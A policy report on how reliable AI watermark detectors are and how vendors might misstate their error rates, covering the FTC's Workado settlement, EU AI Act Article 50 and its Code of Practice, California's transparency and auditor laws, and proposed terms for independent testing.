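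The companies' behaviour in 2026 also offers mixed evidence that fear of losing users drives their decisions. In the EU, where every rival has the same duty, OpenAI is adding the watermark by default for eligible users. Elsewhere, it is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", as quoted by Rijo. A company worried about losing users would do this, but OpenAI explains it as "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that Anthropic marks text from its new models wherever it offers Claude. The fear of losing users therefore does not determine every company's choice.

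Customers have reasons to mind AI marks. Axios notes that a press office could have Claude tidy or translate a release its staff wrote, and the result would carry an AI mark. Two analysts quoted in Information Age expect some employees to turn to unapproved tools to avoid such marks, but another expert in the same article doubts that ordinary users will change their habits at this stage. Neither prediction comes with figures on how many people have switched.

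### Why a vendor might understate

Vendors also publish unflattering figures. OpenAI reported the steep fall in detection after editing and the large differences between languages. According to Rijo, it keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". In *Advancing content provenance*, OpenAI says of its image checks that "no detection method is foolproof". Anthropic gives similar warnings about its text watermark.

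Admitting a detector's limits may be honest, but it also protects the company. If a university expels a student because of a false positive, a vendor that promised near-perfect detection is worse off than one that warned against relying on the result. A mark can also link the vendor's product to a fraud or a defamatory article, which gives the vendor little reason to advertise how well its detector works.

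EU rules give vendors two more reasons to understate reliability. The AI Act requires marks to be reliable only as far as technically feasible, so a vendor benefits if regulators believe that little is feasible. The Code of Practice lets vendors restrict access to text detectors for as long as these remain less reliable, so a vendor that reported 99.9% detection on everyday text would find it hard to justify keeping its detector closed.

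Too low a figure is risky as well, because it casts doubt on whether the watermark satisfies the Act. A vendor therefore benefits most from a result that is good enough to comply but poor enough to excuse the restrictions. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has adjusted its numbers to achieve this, but outsiders should check low figures as carefully as high ones.

### How selective reporting misleads without a false statement

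A vendor can mislead with accurate figures, most simply by choosing the test material. Suppose a detector catches 95% of marked essays and 20% of marked code, and customers generate equal amounts of each. In actual use, it catches 57.5% of marked output. If the vendor tests a sample of 90% essays and 10% code, it can truthfully report 87.5%.

A vendor can also give numbers only for its good results. Rijo found that the text of OpenAI's launch page gave percentages for psychology but described the weaker mathematics results only in words. OpenAI did disclose the weakness, but a journalist who needs one number for an article will probably use a psychology percentage.

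Vendors can also overstate reliability when they compare their watermark with others. OpenAI said that textGrain compared favourably with other watermarks but gave no figures, and said it would add details to its technical report in the following weeks. By then, many readers will have seen the claim, and few will return for the evidence. A vendor can also run ten comparisons and publish only the favourable ones.

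Finally, a vendor can leave out whole tests. If it runs an evaluation, dislikes the result, changes the threshold and runs it again, the published figure may be accurate for the last run but overstate reliability on new text. Readers can't tell this from the published report, but they can ask the vendor to list every evaluation it ran for the product, including those it abandoned, and to state how closely the test material resembles what customers generate. A refusal leaves open the possibility that bad results exist, but doesn't prove it.

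### The US case against Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise accuracy they cannot support. It did so in 2025 against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, which sold a style-based text detector. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) summarises the complaint and the proposed settlement.

Workado claimed that its detector could tell human from AI text with over 98% accuracy, across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The complaint alleges that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. In tests on non-academic AI-generated text, the detector was about 53% accurate.

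The FTC describes the 53% figure in slightly different ways. Its notice implies that the test contained only AI-generated text. If so, 53% is a detection rate, and the detector missed nearly half of the texts. In a press release, the FTC calls the figure the accuracy on "general-purpose content", which could include human writing. On an even mix of human and AI text, tossing a coin would score 50%. Either way, the vendor's claim was far off. Neither document gives a false-positive rate.

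Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The commissioners approved it by three votes to none, according to the FTC. The proposed order applies to any Workado product that claims to detect AI-generated or AI-altered content, including images and video. Its main terms are:

- Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them.
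- It must keep that evidence.
- It must post a description of the evidence on the product's web pages no later than one day after making a claim.
- It must email eligible customers about the settlement.
- It must report on its compliance after one year and in the three years that follow.

The order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions. None of its nine provisions imposes a fine.

The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it, so a lack of evidence would have been enough, even without proof that the figure was false. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, and a buyer can do the same by asking for the test report behind an advertised figure. The order's requirement to post the evidence would be even more useful if it applied to every seller, but it binds only Workado.

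The evidence other sellers must be able to show is also less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. Because Workado settled, no court decided whether a smaller gap than 98% against 53% would also have broken the law.

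### What EU law requires, and since when

The FTC case concerned an advertising claim. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act goes further and requires providers to make their AI output detectable, whether or not they advertise it as detectable. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

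The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems on the market before then had until 2 December, according to the European Commission. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million.

Article 50(2) sets no minimum detection rate. A provider whose detector misses half of all short texts could argue that nothing better is feasible, and an authority would have to judge whether that is true. This is difficult because a low rate, such as the 42% for Romanian in the OpenAI figures, might be the limit of the technology or might only reflect how strong the vendor chose to make the watermark.

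The Code of Practice is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But the European Commission says enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to it. Garina adds that companies that don't sign may face greater scrutiny. The evidence the Code accepts is therefore likely to matter a great deal in practice.

### Tests that vendors run on themselves

Signatories to the European Commission's Code commit to testing their marks and detectors before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. Until recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks exist, they use internal benchmarks and industry best practice. They may, but don't have to, invite independent experts, especially to attack the marks and look for weaknesses.

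So a vendor can design the test, run it on its own system and score the results. The authorities can review those results, but the testing commitments don't require the vendor to publish them. A company that builds an app on another vendor's model may also rely on that vendor's tests, so one badly designed benchmark could support the compliance claims of hundreds of apps.

Recognised benchmarks would help, but vendors will have some influence over those too. The Code encourages signatories to develop public benchmarks and to join a task force, which the EU's AI Office would consult before endorsing any benchmark. Excluding vendors would be a mistake because they know the technology best, but a vendor whose watermark fails on computer code would benefit from a benchmark that includes little of it.

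In June 2026, Garina wrote that common benchmarks had yet to emerge. The public benchmarks described earlier differ too much to serve as a common standard. A buyer who hears that a product "meets the EU benchmark" should ask which benchmark that is and whether the AI Office has endorsed it.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can get much closer to the evidence than other outsiders. If they give reasons and need it for their work, signatories must provide:

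- documentation that describes at a high level how the company has carried out the Code's measures;
- access to the marking and detection systems themselves.

The access is probably more useful than the documentation. An authority that can operate both systems could generate matched texts with and without the watermark, which nobody outside Anthropic can currently do for Claude. It could then measure both error rates and check whether the settings in the vendor's tests match those in the live product.

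The public may not see the results, because Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that authorities obtain. A vendor has good reason to keep its watermark key confidential. The case for treating an error rate as a trade secret is less clear, but the Code does not specify whether authorities may publish one.

Researchers and journalists can still press vendors to act by reporting failures. Signatories commit to monitoring "substantiated compliance shortcomings" that third parties report, and to correcting them. A tester who finds a product exporting unmarked files can send the vendor the files, dates and account details, with a copy to the authority, and later ask what the vendor changed. A vendor could more easily dismiss a vague complaint that "the watermark doesn't work".

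It is uncertain how strictly authorities will use their powers. Garina expects much to depend on how they interpret the requirements. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency duties date from 20 July, less than two weeks before the first deadline. For older systems, the duty began only on 2 December, so a contested case about one could hardly finish by the end of the year.

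### California's free verification tools

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and in effect since 2 August 2026, requires large AI providers to offer the public a free "AI detection tool" for checking images, video and audio. Not all providers seem to have been ready. Two weeks after the law took effect, Gonzalez (2026) described such tools as missing in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*.

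The state soon rewrote the requirement. A further law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool". The new name suits what the tool does, which is to look for marks that the provider embedded. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the main changes:

- The law now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Previously, it covered only those with more than a million monthly users.
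- A provider may use another company's tool, and may set reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use.
- The tool need not flag minor changes such as cropping or resizing.
- A provider may not demand more personal information from users than it strictly needs to comply.

Users must be able to upload a file or give a web address, and providers must collect feedback on how well the tool works. The embedded mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. It must state or link to the provider's name, the system and its version, and the time of creation.

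The law does not cover text, so a company could fully comply without giving Californians any way to check an essay. The requirements that Morrison Foerster describes also include no error rates, so a free tool could miss many marked files without obviously breaking the law. For images, though, outsiders can use a free tool to measure those rates if the access limits allow enough queries.

The law extends to large online platforms and sites that host AI models on 1 January 2027, and to makers of cameras and other recording devices on 1 January 2028, according to TechInformed. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

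### Who pays for, selects and can block a test

None of these laws guarantees the public an independent test. An outside test may still depend on the vendor in ways its report doesn't mention. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Kind of test | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who can block the test or its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test under the EU Code | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor decides what to publish; authorities can review the results |
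| Outside experts under the EU Code | The vendor | Usually the vendor; the Code does not specify | Depends on the contract |
| Research through a restricted text detector | The researchers, but the vendor approves their access | The researchers or their funders | The vendor can refuse access, within the Code's limits |
| Inspection by an EU authority | The authority | The authority | Confidentiality rules may keep results private |
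| Test of a detector on open sale | The tester | The tester | Nobody directly, though the terms of use may restrict testing |

Letting a vendor veto publication can do more harm than letting it pay for the test. Suppose a vendor claims a false-positive rate of at most 1%, but the true rate is 2%. In a test with 300 human texts, the detector has about a 15% chance of flagging three or fewer, an apparent rate of 1% or less. If the vendor commissions five such tests and may suppress any of them, it has a 55% chance of getting at least one misleading report that appears to support its claim, even if every tester is competent and honest (1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56 with the rounded figure).

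California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, its governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The first sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The second creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing.

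The laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An inspection of how a vendor manages its watermark keys might fit this definition if the vendor uses the watermark to comply with the AI Transparency Act. Nemecek and colleagues wanted such an inspection but found no accredited body to perform it. A test through a public detection service may fall outside the definition because it involves no access to internal systems. With registration, a buyer could confirm that an auditor is on the state's list but would still need to know who chose and paid the auditor.

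### Minimum terms for an independent test

A vendor can pay for a test and provide the access without controlling the result. The agreement should contain at least these terms:

1. A body without a stake in the result, such as a university or a regulator, selects the tester. The vendor can point out conflicts of interest but has no veto.
2. If the vendor pays, it pays that body the full amount in advance, whatever the result. The tester does no other paid work for the vendor during the test.
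3. The tester chooses the products and the test items, and the vendor does not learn the origin of any item until the results are final.
4. The vendor provides the same detector that its users get, with enough queries for the planned sample. It states the version and threshold, and reports any change during the test.
5. The vendor agrees in writing not to close accounts or take legal action over work that follows the plan.
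6. The tester publishes all the results, even if the vendor withdraws halfway. The vendor has a fixed period, for example 30 days, to point out errors. It can ask the tester to remove keys and details that would directly help an attacker, and the body that selected the tester settles any dispute.
7. The report names the funder, lists anything the vendor withheld, and states the product versions and dates to which the results apply.
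8. The vendor discloses every other outside test of the same product that it has commissioned, including unfinished ones.

The third and sixth terms matter most. A tester the vendor chose and paid can still produce useful evidence if the vendor controls neither the sample nor the publication. Without those two terms, even a fully independent tester may measure only the vendor's best product or write a report that is never published.

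Some vendors will object that open publication helps attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the key or a working method of forgery, but not the error rates on ordinary content. OpenAI has already published detection rates for edited content.

A small research group can rarely negotiate all eight terms, particularly when the vendor controls access to the detector. But the group can ask the vendor about the third, fifth and sixth terms before accepting access, and publish the answers alongside its results.
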